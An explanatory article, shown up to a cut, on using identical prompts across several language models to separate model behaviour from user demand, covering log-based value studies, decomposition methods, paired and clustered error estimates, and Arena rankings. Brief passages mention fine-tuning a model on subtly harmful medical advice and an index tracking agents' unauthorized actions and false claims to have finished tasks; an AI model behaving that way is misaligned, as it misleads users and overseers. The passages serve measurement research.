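# Comparing several models on identical real-world prompts to separate model preference from user demand

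## Why can't one model's conversation logs show what that model prefers?

A large language model's conversation logs reflect its users as well as the model, because in ordinary use the model only responds to what people ask. The companies that run chat assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini hold logs of millions of conversations, and researchers use such logs to describe how warm a model is, what it refuses and which values appear in its advice. Comparing several models on identical real-world prompts helps show how much of this behaviour comes from the model and how much comes from its users.

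A *prompt* is the input a model responds to. In a longer conversation, it includes everything up to and including the user's latest message. *Deployment logs* are stored conversations between users and a model in ordinary use, as opposed to test questions that researchers write. *User demand* is what a model's users ask for and how often they make each kind of request. The *prompt mix* is the share of each kind of request in a set of prompts, such as 80% coding and 20% advice.

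A *model tendency* is how often a model shows a given behaviour on a stated set of prompts. "Warm in 20% of last week's conversations" is a tendency, and anyone with the logs can count it. Saying that a model has a *model preference* is a stronger claim, because a preference is a stable disposition to favour one kind of task, value or outcome over another. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in nearly this sense, for stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. The study looked for these dispositions by making 20 models choose between tasks and then perform them. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives when asked in general terms, and its revealed preferences are the pattern in its decisions in concrete cases.

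Conversation logs hold many concrete cases, but they reveal a model's preferences less clearly than purchases reveal a shopper's. A shopper chooses one item over another. A chat assistant has some latitude in how it responds, but it does not choose its users or their questions.

### Reading values from 700,000 conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, made the first large-scale attempt to infer a model's values from its logs. They drew a random sample of 700,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between February 18 and 25, 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for 91% of them. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how much subjective judgement each conversation called for on a four-level scale, from questions like what the capital of France is to questions like whether to change careers. The researchers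 kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) in the top two levels.

The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response. To protect privacy, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the sampled conversations instead of a person, and list the values in the assistant's messages in labels of one to four words. Its instructions were to look for places where the assistant endorsed the user's values, raised considerations the user had not, or redirected a request. For example, if a user complained that a job did not match their role, advice to reshape the role would be labelled "personal agency", and advice to treat the mismatch as a chance to learn would be labelled "professional growth". The model recorded users' own values only when users stated them outright. Six reviewers checked the method on 80 other conversations, which users had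 submitted as feedback, and agreed with the labels for the assistant's values in 98.8% of cases.

The resulting catalogue has 3,307 distinct values for Claude and 2,483 for users. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the subjective conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%. Three quarters of the values were far rarer, each occurring less than 0.04% of the time.

What Claude expressed depended heavily on what people wanted from it. Requests for relationship advice brought out "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect"; analysis of controversial historical events brought out "historical accuracy"; discussions of technology ethics brought out "human agency". To find such links, Huang and colleagues set up a table with values in the rows and tasks in the columns and computed for each cell

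r = (O − E) / √( E · (1 − p_row) · (1 − p_column) )

where O is the number of times the value occurred in that task, E is the number one would expect if values and tasks had nothing to do with each other (row total times column total, divided by the grand total), and the two p's are the shares of all observations that fall in that row and that column. A large positive r means that the value is over-represented in the task. For "historical accuracy" in the analysis of controversial events, r was 24.55.

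The values Claude expressed also depended on those the user expressed. Claude often repeated the user's value, such as "authenticity", but it responded to "deception" with "ethical integrity" and "honesty". It strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of the subjective conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%, mostly when people sought harmful or unethical content. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, both expressed the same value 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted.

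### What the study lacks

All of this is a careful description of what happened on Claude.ai in one week, but it is shaky as a description of Claude's character. In the formula above, the expected count E comes from the same table as the observed count O. So "more than expected" means more than Claude's own average over all tasks, not more than another assistant would have produced when the same person asked for the same advice. The study's numbers would be the same whether every competent assistant talks about healthy boundaries when a user describes a bad relationship or Claude does it twice as often as the rest.

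Huang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem while checking their labels. When a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, "religious devotion" shapes the text and counts as a value of the AI under their definition, but they doubted that one could say Claude holds it. They write that it is "impossible to fully determine underlying values from conversational data alone", and they present the values they found as patterns in responses and make no claims about intrinsic properties of the model.

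*RAIL in the Wild* (2025) sorted the values in Anthropic's dataset under headings for responsible AI, found few that related to privacy, accountability and parts of fairness, and took the low counts as a sign of "room for improvement" in Claude. That may be true, but the counts cannot establish it because they also depend on what users ask for. An assistant has little reason to bring up data protection when someone wants a cover letter or a short story. If more people had asked about medical records or workplace surveillance that week, the count for privacy would very likely have risen without any change to the model.

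Cases where the model resists the user are the best evidence logs can offer of its own contribution, because the response goes against what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary for general readers, suggests that these cases might reflect Claude's "deepest, most immovable values". That is plausible, but the 3.0% resistance rate depends on how many people tried to obtain harmful content, and another company's model might have refused the same requests.

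### Two models and their warmth

In a hypothetical example, model A and model B each serve their own users, and a researcher counts how often each model sounds warm.

| | Coding requests | Advice requests | Warm responses in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: share of prompts | 80% | 20% | |
| Model A: sounds warm in | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Model B: share of prompts | 30% | 70% | |
| Model B: sounds warm in | 8% | 50% | 37.4% |

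The last column is a weighted average. For A it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20, and for B it is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 50 = 37.4. B's total is nearly twice A's, yet A is warmer on both coding requests (10% against 8%) and advice (60% against 50%). B's total is higher only because its users mostly want advice, and both models are warmer when giving advice. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The 17.4-point gap combines a difference in user demand, which raises B's total relative to A's, with a difference between the models, which lowers it.

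The shares in the table are invented, but differences of that size between real products are plausible. Fortune (2025) reported that computer programming made up 4.2% of messages to ChatGPT, against 36% for Claude. Even models from one company receive different work. Anthropic's March usage report (2026) found that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, the company's most capable model class at the time, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. The share was 34% for software developers' tasks and 12% for tutors' tasks.

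The mix of requests also changes over time for the same product. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal matters made up around 35% of Claude's chat and Cowork (a product for longer office tasks) conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people turn from business correspondence and slide decks to emotional support and medical questions. A warmth score from Saturday's logs would probably be higher than one from Wednesday's, but the difference wouldn't be evidence that the model's preferences had changed.

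### The missing counterfactual

Each log entry contains one prompt and one response. It doesn't include the *counterfactual*, which is what a different model would have written to the same person at the same moment. Each model's logs contain only its responses to its own users, but finding out whether model A is warmer than model B requires both models' responses to the same users.

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, put this in the notation of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Y(a) is the outcome if model a handles a request, for example 1 for a warm response and 0 for any other. We want the average of Y(a) over *all* the requests, including those that other models handled. Model a's log gives the average only over the requests that model a handled. The two averages agree if requests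 were assigned to models at random, but otherwise there is no reason to expect them to.

*Confounding* occurs when a third factor affects both which model responds and how the response turns out. In the warmth example, that factor is the kind of request. Frauen and colleagues describe a router, software that decides which model handles each request. If the router sends harder questions to the larger model, a direct comparison of logged results can make that model look worse. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) discusses confounding that is harder to spot because it comes from the user. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for concise summaries and also rate those summaries more favourably, so the model's high score partly reflects who chose it.

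Collecting more of the same logs does not help. Another million conversations would make the estimates of 20% for A and 37.4% for B more precise, but B would still look like the warmer model.

### Two ways to supply it

One remedy is *statistical adjustment*. The researcher sorts the logged conversations by kind of request, compares the models within each kind, and weights the results by the same mix of requests for every model. Weighting B's warmth rates by the mix of requests that A's users send lowers B's total from 37.4% to 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 50% = 16.4%, below A's 20%.

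Huang and colleagues compared a few Claude models, and their figures show that controlling for task can change which model appears most resistant to users' values. Across all subjective conversations, Claude 3 Opus, an older model that some users still chose, strongly resisted the user's values in 9.5% of cases, against 3.0% in the main sample, which was mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Opus was also used for an unusual mix of tasks, with academic papers and creative writing as the top two. The researchers therefore compared the models on two common tasks. In creative writing, the rate of strong resistance was 7.9% for Opus, 9.4% for the main sample and 10.5% for 3.7 Sonnet. In software development, the rates were 0.0%, 0.7% and 0.3%. Opus had the lowest rate on both tasks, but it may well have resisted more on tasks that weren't compared, so these results don't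 show whether it is less resistant overall. Opus's higher rate of strong support remained in creative writing, at 58.7% against 40.2% and 37.2%, and Huang and colleagues conclude that its more "values-laden" manner persists after controlling for task. In software development, however, its rate of strong support was the lowest of the three.

Adjustment can correct only for differences that were recorded, and only if the categories are fine enough. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) controls for topic and the values users express as well as task. Still, "advice" is a broad category. Suppose it covers bereavement and tax, and that A and B behave identically, with warmth in 90% of responses about bereavement and 30% of those about tax. If half of A's advice requests concern bereavement and only a third of B's do, A will sound warm in 60% of its advice and B in 50%.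 Two identical models could therefore produce the figures in the table above. For routers, Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to remove the confounding.

The other remedy is to generate the missing responses by giving both models *identical prompts*. The researcher sends the requests from A's users to B as well, then counts the warm responses from each model. The researcher doesn't have to decide in advance whether bereavement and tax are separate categories, because both models answer the same requests.

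Running several models on the same prompts allows a direct comparison of behaviours that can be judged from the text, such as warmth or refusal. It doesn't show how the user would have rated the other responses, because the person who wrote the prompt never saw them. Jin and Syrgkanis's design therefore reruns models on stored prompts to collect responses, and uses a separate small experiment to collect ratings. The experiment assigns models to users at random, so the users' own choice of model doesn't affect the ratings.

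## What does a comparison on identical prompts measure?

A *same-prompt comparison* gives identical prompts to two or more models and measures how much their responses differ. The result is an average over the prompts, so it depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the models.

Let x be a prompt and R_m(x) the response of model m to it. The response is partly random, because a language model writes by drawing each next word from a list of weighted candidates, and a second run on the same prompt usually produces different text. Let s_m(x) be the share of responses R_m(x) that would show some behaviour over very many runs. If A sounds warm in 60% of its responses to a message about a lost job, then s_A(x) = 0.6 for that message. The difference between models A and B on x is

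d(x) = s_A(x) − s_B(x)

and its average over a prompt mix P is

D(P) = Σ p(x) · d(x)

where p(x) is the share of prompt x in the mix and the sum runs over all the prompts. Jin and Syrgkanis make the same distinction between a model's value in a single context and its average over a population of contexts. They define the average only for the population their contexts came from, and carrying it over to another population takes extra assumptions.

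"Model m" here means a model together with the way someone runs it, including any standing instructions, the sampling temperature (how random the draws are) and the amount of reasoning before the answer. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning on, even the version trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. We therefore count a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two models when calculating d(x).

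### How the average depends on the mix

In the warmth example, A is 2 percentage points warmer than B on coding requests (10% against 8%) and 10 points warmer on advice (60% against 50%), so the average difference depends on the proportion of each in the prompt mix.

| Prompt mix | Coding | Advice | A's warmth minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's users | 80% | 20% | 3.6 points |
| Halfway between the two | 55% | 45% | 5.6 points |
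| B's users | 30% | 70% | 7.6 points |

All three figures are correct, and the models are the same in every row. If A were 5 points warmer on every prompt, every row would show 5 points whatever the mix. The mix matters only because the models differ more on some prompts than on others.

The mix of prompts can change the sign of the average difference. Suppose A were 2 points warmer on coding but 10 points cooler on advice. A would then be warmer on average only if advice made up less than a sixth of the prompts. At exactly one sixth, the average difference would be zero, although the models would differ on both kinds of request. So it helps to report the difference for each kind of request alongside the average. An average is hard to interpret if the mix isn't stated.

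### Splitting the 17.4-point gap

In their own logs, B sounded warm in 37.4% of responses and A in 20%. The *Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder method* splits this gap into a demand part, which comes from the mix of requests, and a model part, which comes from the warmth rates. For each kind of request, the demand part is the difference in shares times the average of the two models' warmth rates, and the model part is the difference in warmth rates times the average of the two shares. All differences are B minus A, so a positive number raises B's total relative to A's.

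| | Coding | Advice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average warmth rate | 9% | 55% | |
| Difference in share | −50 points | +50 points | |
| **Demand part** | −4.5 | +27.5 | **+23.0** |
| Average share | 55% | 45% | |
| Difference in warmth rate | −2 points | −10 points | |
| **Model part** | −1.1 | −4.5 | **−5.6** |

The two parts add up to 23.0 − 5.6 = 17.4 points, with nothing left over. This works for any numbers. With p for a share and r for a rate, it is always true that

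p_B·r_B − p_A·r_A = (p_B − p_A)·(r_A + r_B)/2 + (r_B − r_A)·(p_A + p_B)/2

and the method applies this line to each kind of request and adds up the results.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955 to compare rates, such as death rates, between populations that differ in age, sex and race. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, unaware of Kitagawa's paper, developed a regression version in 1973 while studying wages. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two versions coincide when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory factors are categories and the regression is an ordinary linear one. These conditions hold when an ordinary linear regression predicts whether a response is warm from whether the task is coding or advice.

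The two parts of a difference can have opposite signs in real data too. A worked example for students in Rodríguez's *Rates and Standardization* compares Sweden, with 10.5 deaths per thousand people, and Kazakhstan, with 7.4. Kazakhstan has the higher death rate at every age, but Sweden's population is much older. The difference in age mix raises Sweden's overall rate by 7.6 deaths per thousand relative to Kazakhstan's, and Sweden's lower rates at each age reduce it by 4.5.

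The split between the model part and the demand part depends on which shares are used. With A's shares, the model part is −3.6 and the demand part is +21.0. With B's shares, they are −7.6 and +25.0. The average shares give the midpoint, which treats the two models alike but is no more correct than the other two splits. Kitagawa also described a version with a third part, for the interaction between mix and rates. With A's users and A's warmth rates as the baseline, this version divides the gap into 25.0 for demand, −3.6 for the models and −4.0 for the interaction.

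The bigger weakness is that Kitagawa's formula treats the model part as a residual, meaning whatever the recorded categories fail to explain. Economists have the same problem with pay gaps. A gap that remains after controlling for years of schooling may come from discrimination, but it may also come from one group having gone to worse schools. In the warmth example, the method would count an unrecorded difference in the mix of bereavement and tax questions as a difference between models.

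A same-prompt comparison avoids this. Suppose a researcher pools prompts from both sets of users, 55% coding and 45% advice, and runs both models on all of them. Both models then get the same mix of prompts, even on distinctions nobody recorded, so the demand part is zero. If the warmth rates in the example reflect only the models, B will come out 5.6 points cooler. If bereavement and tax questions account for the 10-point difference on advice, that difference will disappear.

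### Why pairing helps

A sample of prompts gives only an estimate of D(P), and using identical prompts also makes this estimate more precise. Suppose a researcher runs A and B once on each of 10,000 prompts and counts how often each model gives an unrequested warning.

| | B shows it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shows it | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| A does not | 150 | 9,250 | 9,400 |
| Total | 450 | 9,550 | 10,000 |

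A shows the behaviour on 6.0% of prompts and B on 4.5%, a difference of 1.5 points. The *standard error* measures how much this difference would typically vary from one sample of prompts to another. If A and B had answered separate sets of 10,000 prompts, it would combine the uncertainty of two independent percentages:

√( (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.045 × 0.955) / 10,000 ) = 0.0032, or 0.32 points

With identical prompts, the researcher can instead score each prompt by its difference. The score is +1 on the 300 prompts where only A shows the behaviour, −1 on the 150 where only B does, and 0 on the other 9,550. The average score is again 1.5 points, but the scores vary less:

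√( (450 / 10,000 − 0.015²) / 10,000 ) = 0.0021, or 0.21 points

The 300 prompts on which both models show the behaviour now each contribute a difference of zero. A sample that happened to contain more of these prompts would raise both models' percentages. This shared variation adds to the variance of each percentage in the unpaired calculation, but cancels in the paired one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the reduction in variance as twice the covariance of the two models' scores, which is positive whenever the models tend to show the behaviour on the same prompts. If A and B were unrelated, both would show the behaviour on about 27 prompts instead of 300, and pairing would not reduce the variance.

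With 10,000 prompts, the difference is clear whether or not the comparison is paired. With 1,000 prompts and the same proportions, the 1.5-point difference would be 2.2 standard errors from zero in a paired comparison and 1.5 in an unpaired one. The usual threshold is 1.96, so only the paired difference would be statistically significant. An unpaired comparison needs about 2.2 times as many prompts for each model to reach the same precision.

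The gain from pairing varies across real tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 shared exam questions. Pairing lowered the standard error of a difference from roughly 1.6 points to 1.3. This barely changed which results were significant, and five of the 15 differences between models passed the threshold with or without pairing. Correcting for the number of comparisons left only three. The correction is necessary because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. In the paper's simulation of four equally good models, at least one spurious difference appeared 19% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test. False alarms are a greater risk in studies of behaviour than in exam comparisons, because a researcher may compare several models on hundreds of behaviours or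 values at once.

### Running each model more than once

With one response per prompt, the researcher sees whether A showed the behaviour that time but does not learn s_A(x). Two quite different pairs of models could have produced the counts in the table.

In the first case, both models are perfectly consistent. A always shows the behaviour on its 600 prompts and B always shows it on its 450, so the models differ completely on 450 prompts. In the second case, 900 prompts can bring out the behaviour, and on each of them A shows it two-thirds of the time and B half the time. One run of each model would typically give the same counts as in the first case: 600 for A, 450 for B and 300 for both. But the models now differ by only 17 percentage points on each of the 900 prompts. Two runs of A alone would disagree on about 400 prompts, nearly as many as A and B do. The number of prompts on which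 two models disagree is therefore a poor measure of how different they are.

Repeated runs tell the two cases apart. They can also make the average more precise. If each model responds K times to each of n prompts, the variance of the estimated difference, which is the square of its standard error, is

( ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K ) / n

where ω² is how much the true difference d(x) varies between prompts, and the two σ² terms are how much each model's responses vary on a fixed prompt. With the consistent models, the σ² terms are zero and extra runs are a waste. With the variable models, ten runs each would bring the standard error down from 0.21 points to 0.08. The same number of responses spent on ten times as many prompts would bring it down to 0.07. New prompts reduce all three terms, so where logs are plentiful they are the better purchase for an average, and repeated runs are more useful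 for rare kinds of request or for studying single prompts.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a test with only 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, the smallest detectable difference between two typical models is about 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging scores over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain for behaviours such as warmth or refusal could be larger or smaller.

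Miller advises against lowering the temperature as an easier way to remove the randomness, because it changes the quantity being measured. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and certainty across a set of true-or-false questions, its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every question right where that chance was above one half and the rest wrong, which raises its score to 75%. A comparison meant to describe models in use should run them at the settings their users get.

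Kaplan's *null test*, which compares two independent samples from the same model, is a useful check on the whole procedure. The difference should be zero within the stated error. If two samples from model A differ by 1 point, a 1.5-point difference between models A and B is weak evidence that the models differ.

### When one user supplies many prompts

The formulas so far treat the 10,000 prompts as independent draws. Prompts from real logs often aren't independent, because one person may contribute dozens on related subjects and in the same style. If that style makes B's replies unusually stiff, they will be stiff in all of that person's conversations.

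The remedy is a *clustered* standard error, which treats the users as the independent units:

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ_u ( Σ_i (d_i − d̄) )² )

Here d_i is the observed difference on prompt i, d̄ is the overall average, the inner sum runs over user u's prompts, and the outer sum runs over users. When one user's differences all fall on the same side of d̄, their deviations add up before being squared, which makes the error larger.

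Suppose the 10,000 prompts came from 1,000 people with ten prompts each. If the differences on each person's prompts are uncorrelated, the standard error stays at 0.21 points. If their correlation is 0.3, it rises to 0.41. If each person's ten prompts all give the same difference, it is 0.67, as it would be with 1,000 prompts from 1,000 people. Miller found similar increases on published tests in which several questions share a passage or are translations of one another, with clustered standard errors between 1.1 and 3 times the ordinary ones.

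Pairing partly protects against this. If a user writes only about grief, both models will respond warmly, and the shared warmth cancels in the difference d_i. Only habits that affect the two models differently still influence d_i.

Clustering by user requires knowing who the users are. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied how people react to refusals in two public collections of chat logs. Kireyev clustered by internet address in WildChat, which keeps a scrambled version of each address, and by groups of nearly identical prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has no user identifier. For one model, refused users appeared more likely to continue, the opposite of the expected effect. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request.

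Clustering standard errors by user doesn't change the average, so heavy users still count in proportion to the number of prompts they sent. Averaging within each user first, and then across users, gives each person equal weight. The result describes the typical user instead of the typical request, and the two averages may differ.

### Adjusting the logs of three Claude models

Running several models on identical prompts takes computing time and access to the prompts. A company that already has logs from several models could try to estimate the same quantity by statistical adjustment. Anthropic did this on a large scale in its July 2026 study of Claude's values, so the study is a good test of how well adjustment can work.

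The researchers sampled 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. They drew equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from the 20 most common languages on the site, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. They grouped the 3,307 values from Huang and colleagues' catalogue into 339 broader values and had Claude mark each as present or absent in every conversation. Claude also labelled the task, topic and user values that the researchers controlled for.

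The study then used a standard technique for finding patterns in large tables to reduce the 339 values to four axes, based on which values tended to occur together. The axes run from deference to caution, from warmth to rigor, from depth to brevity, and from candor to execution. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, they capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after the controls.

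Anthropic reports each model's average position in standard deviations (σ) from the mean of all conversations. These are the positions it gives for three of the axes:

| | Deference or caution | Warmth or rigor | Depth or brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14σ towards deference | 0.17σ towards warmth | 0.14σ towards brevity |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.09σ towards deference | 0.10σ towards rigor | 0.08σ towards brevity |
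| Opus 4.7 | 0.24σ towards caution | towards rigor | 0.23σ towards depth |

No model's average is more than about a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean, and Anthropic calls the differences "small relative to the variation across conversations". The largest gap on the first axis is 0.38σ, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If both models' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. By the same figures, differences between the three models account for roughly 3% of the variation along that axis.

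The differences are still far too large to be sampling noise, so any doubt about these results has to be about bias. With about 100,000 conversations per model, the standard error of each average is around 0.003σ, and even tripling it to account for repeat users would only raise it to about 0.01σ.

Taking the same number of conversations in each language from each model makes the language mix identical, but 100,000 conversations that users chose to have with Sonnet 4.6 can still differ in content from 100,000 that users chose to have with Opus 4.7, which can bias the comparison. Equal language shares also make the prompt mix unusual, because the twentieth most common language counts as much as English. Claude leaned most towards caution in English and most towards deference in Arabic, so the size of the gaps between models may well depend on the languages included.

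Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the profiles fit the models' reputations well. Users had remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. The Decoder points out that agreement with the company's own descriptions isn't an independent check. Users' impressions also come from the same kind of self-chosen conversations as the logs. If people brought lighter, friendlier requests to Sonnet 4.6, it would seem warm both in the logs and by reputation.

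### What the controls can miss

Claude.ai users can choose their model, and their reasons for the choice may affect how they write. Someone who wants company during a bad week may pick Sonnet 4.6 for its reputation for warmth, then write a long, chatty message with a joke in it. Someone who picks Opus 4.7 to critique a plan may write three curt lines. Even if both messages have the same task and topic and state no values, any of the models might respond more warmly to the first.

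Jin and Syrgkanis assume that once the model and its full input are fixed, the user's reasons for choosing that model have no further effect on the response. This is reasonable for a single response, because the input is all the model receives from the user. Comparing models on identical prompts fixes the whole input, including tone, length and jokes. It therefore succeeds where controlling for labels of task, topic and values may fail, because those labels only summarize the input.

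Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are 0.27σ apart on the axis from warmth to rigor. Suppose every model's responses are a full standard deviation warmer when the message is chatty. If the two models were identical, chatty messages would have to be 27 percentage points more common among Sonnet's conversations, after the controls, to produce the whole gap. That would be a large difference to remain after controlling for task and topic, so the users' choices probably explain part of the gap at most. But a difference of 5 or 10 points seems quite possible, and would account for a fifth to a third of it.

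The controls can also remove too much. Anthropic labelled the user's values over the whole conversation, and what a user expresses in the fifth message depends partly on the model's first four responses. If Sonnet 4.6 is playful and the user becomes playful in return, controlling for the user's playfulness subtracts some of Sonnet's own effect. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes a related problem. The user and the model both shape a conversation's history, and the user's part depends on unrecorded traits, so comparing conversations with similar histories may not remove the bias. It is hard to know whether these errors widen or narrow the gaps between the Claude models, and they may partly cancel.

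Finer controls would help with the first problem. Kireyev replaces a few labels with 1,024 numbers that summarise the content of the user's opening message, adds a score for how risky the message is, and compares conversations that are close on both. This method still assumes that nothing outside those numbers affects both the refusal and the user's reaction. Kireyev notes that a feature of style the numbers miss could break this assumption. But Kireyev compares responses from a single model, where whether a given prompt is refused depends much on chance. When Sonnet 4.6 is compared with Opus 4.7, the user has chosen which model responds, and nothing random separates the two groups of conversations. Sending the same opening messages to all three Claude models would remove that choice, at least for the first response.

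## What do pairwise arenas reveal about the models themselves?

A *pairwise arena* is a public site where a user sends a prompt to two unnamed models and votes for one of the responses. The best known is Arena, which opened in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena. It reports more than 10 million monthly users and a total of over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes.

A visitor to Arena types any prompt. The site sends it to two randomly chosen models and shows the responses side by side. The visitor picks one, declares a tie or rejects both as bad, and only then sees the models' names. The ranking excludes votes from modes in which people choose the models themselves, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

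The random draw removes the main weakness of the Claude logs, because users have no say in which models respond.

The two models are only sure to get identical prompts at the start of a session. Arena draws new models after each vote, even if the user continues the same chat. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (LMArena is a former name of Arena) explains that after a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model receives the previous response from its own side of the screen, so the two models continue different conversations. About 70% of votes are the first in their session and avoid this problem.

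### Responses and votes

Each comparison, which Arena calls a battle, produces two responses and a vote. The responses show how two models differ on one prompt, and the vote records which response one user liked better. If someone writes about losing a job, one model might send a long, gentle reply while the other lists five things to do that week. These replies differ in warmth and length whatever the user thinks of them. A user who picks the gentle one may have liked its warmth or its advice, or may have thought it looked more thorough. A tie doesn't mean the responses were alike, because two very different replies can please someone equally.

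Arena's main ranking rests on the votes. It uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each model i a single score s_i and assumes that

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = s_i − s_j

where P is the probability that model i beats model j. The left side is the log-odds of a win, measured in units called *logits*. The published scores stretch this scale so that 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. In the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the main ranking with 1,527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503. A gap of 24 points means that Gemini would win about 53% of the votes between them. That is close to a coin toss, but it doesn't follow that the two models respond alike. One may win over the people who like tables and the other the people who can't stand them.

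Voters also reward presentation. When Arena first adjusted its scores for length and formatting in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Part of the smaller models' success had come from how their responses looked.

Arena has since added rankings that depend less on taste. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists a factual accuracy ranking in July 2026 and an Alignment Index for AI agents in October. The index tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion", meaning false claims to have finished a task. These are model tendencies, so they also depend on the mix of tasks.

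### Finding the differences with VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches paired responses for differences between two models. Each difference, called a "vibe", is an axis that people can perceive, such as tone ranging from formal to friendly.

The search starts with 20 prompts and both models' responses to each. GPT-4o reads them five at a time and proposes axes, and the system keeps those that come up most often. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70b then act as *model judges*, language models that label or score other models' responses. They decide which response is higher on each axis for every pair in a separate set. Each judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, because model judges tend to favour a particular position. A verdict that changes with the order counts as no difference. The two judges' verdicts combine into a score v, which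 is +1 if A's response is higher, −1 if B's is, and 0 if neither is.

An axis must then pass two tests. The judges have to agree with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.2. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so this is a low bar. The axis also has to distinguish the models, which the *separability score* measures:

separability = (1/n) · Σ v(x)

Here n is the number of prompts. If A is friendlier on 50% of prompts, B on 20% and neither on 30%, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The system drops axes that score below 0.05. The separability score is a version of the average difference D(P) that keeps only the direction of each prompt's difference, so it also depends on the prompt mix. If the models differ in opposite directions on different tasks, these differences can cancel out, and the system may drop the axis.

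A simple classifier uses the remaining axes to predict which model wrote which response. GPT-4o then reviews the pairs the classifier got wrong and proposes new axes that might distinguish the two responses in each pair. The system normally runs this cycle three times.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VibeCheck on a set of ChatGPT and human answers whose differences 200 annotators had already described. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, including ChatGPT's formality and lack of personal anecdotes. It missed that ChatGPT may invent facts and that ChatGPT sticks to the literal question. Both traits are harder to see than tone or layout, so the method probably works best for style.

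The researchers compared Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena conversations. Llama was funnier, gave more examples, used more typographic emphasis and was more willing to give controversial responses. GPT-4 and Claude commented more on ethics and limitations. A classifier using the ten best axes of difference matched responses to models with 80% accuracy. A second classifier used the same axes to predict which response the user had voted for, with 61% accuracy. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

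The models' styles were quite easy to tell apart, but knowing them helped only a little in predicting votes. This is partly because the system discards axes that don't separate the models and searches for new ones where the first classifier fails, but never selects axes for their power to predict votes. The other likely reason is that users want different things.

### Users' tastes in 128,317 battles

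In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much users' tastes vary. They used 128,317 English-language battles among 105 models from two public Arena datasets, covering June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. For both responses in each battle, they recorded 13 features of style, such as length, tables, emoji and hedging. A model judge, GLM 5.2, scored factual accuracy from 0 to 10. In 81% of cases, a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with it on whether accuracy was low, middling or high.

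They then fitted a *choice model*, a statistical model from economics that infers what people value from what they pick. In outline, a response from model m is worth

U = β · style + δ_m − w · L(accuracy) + chance

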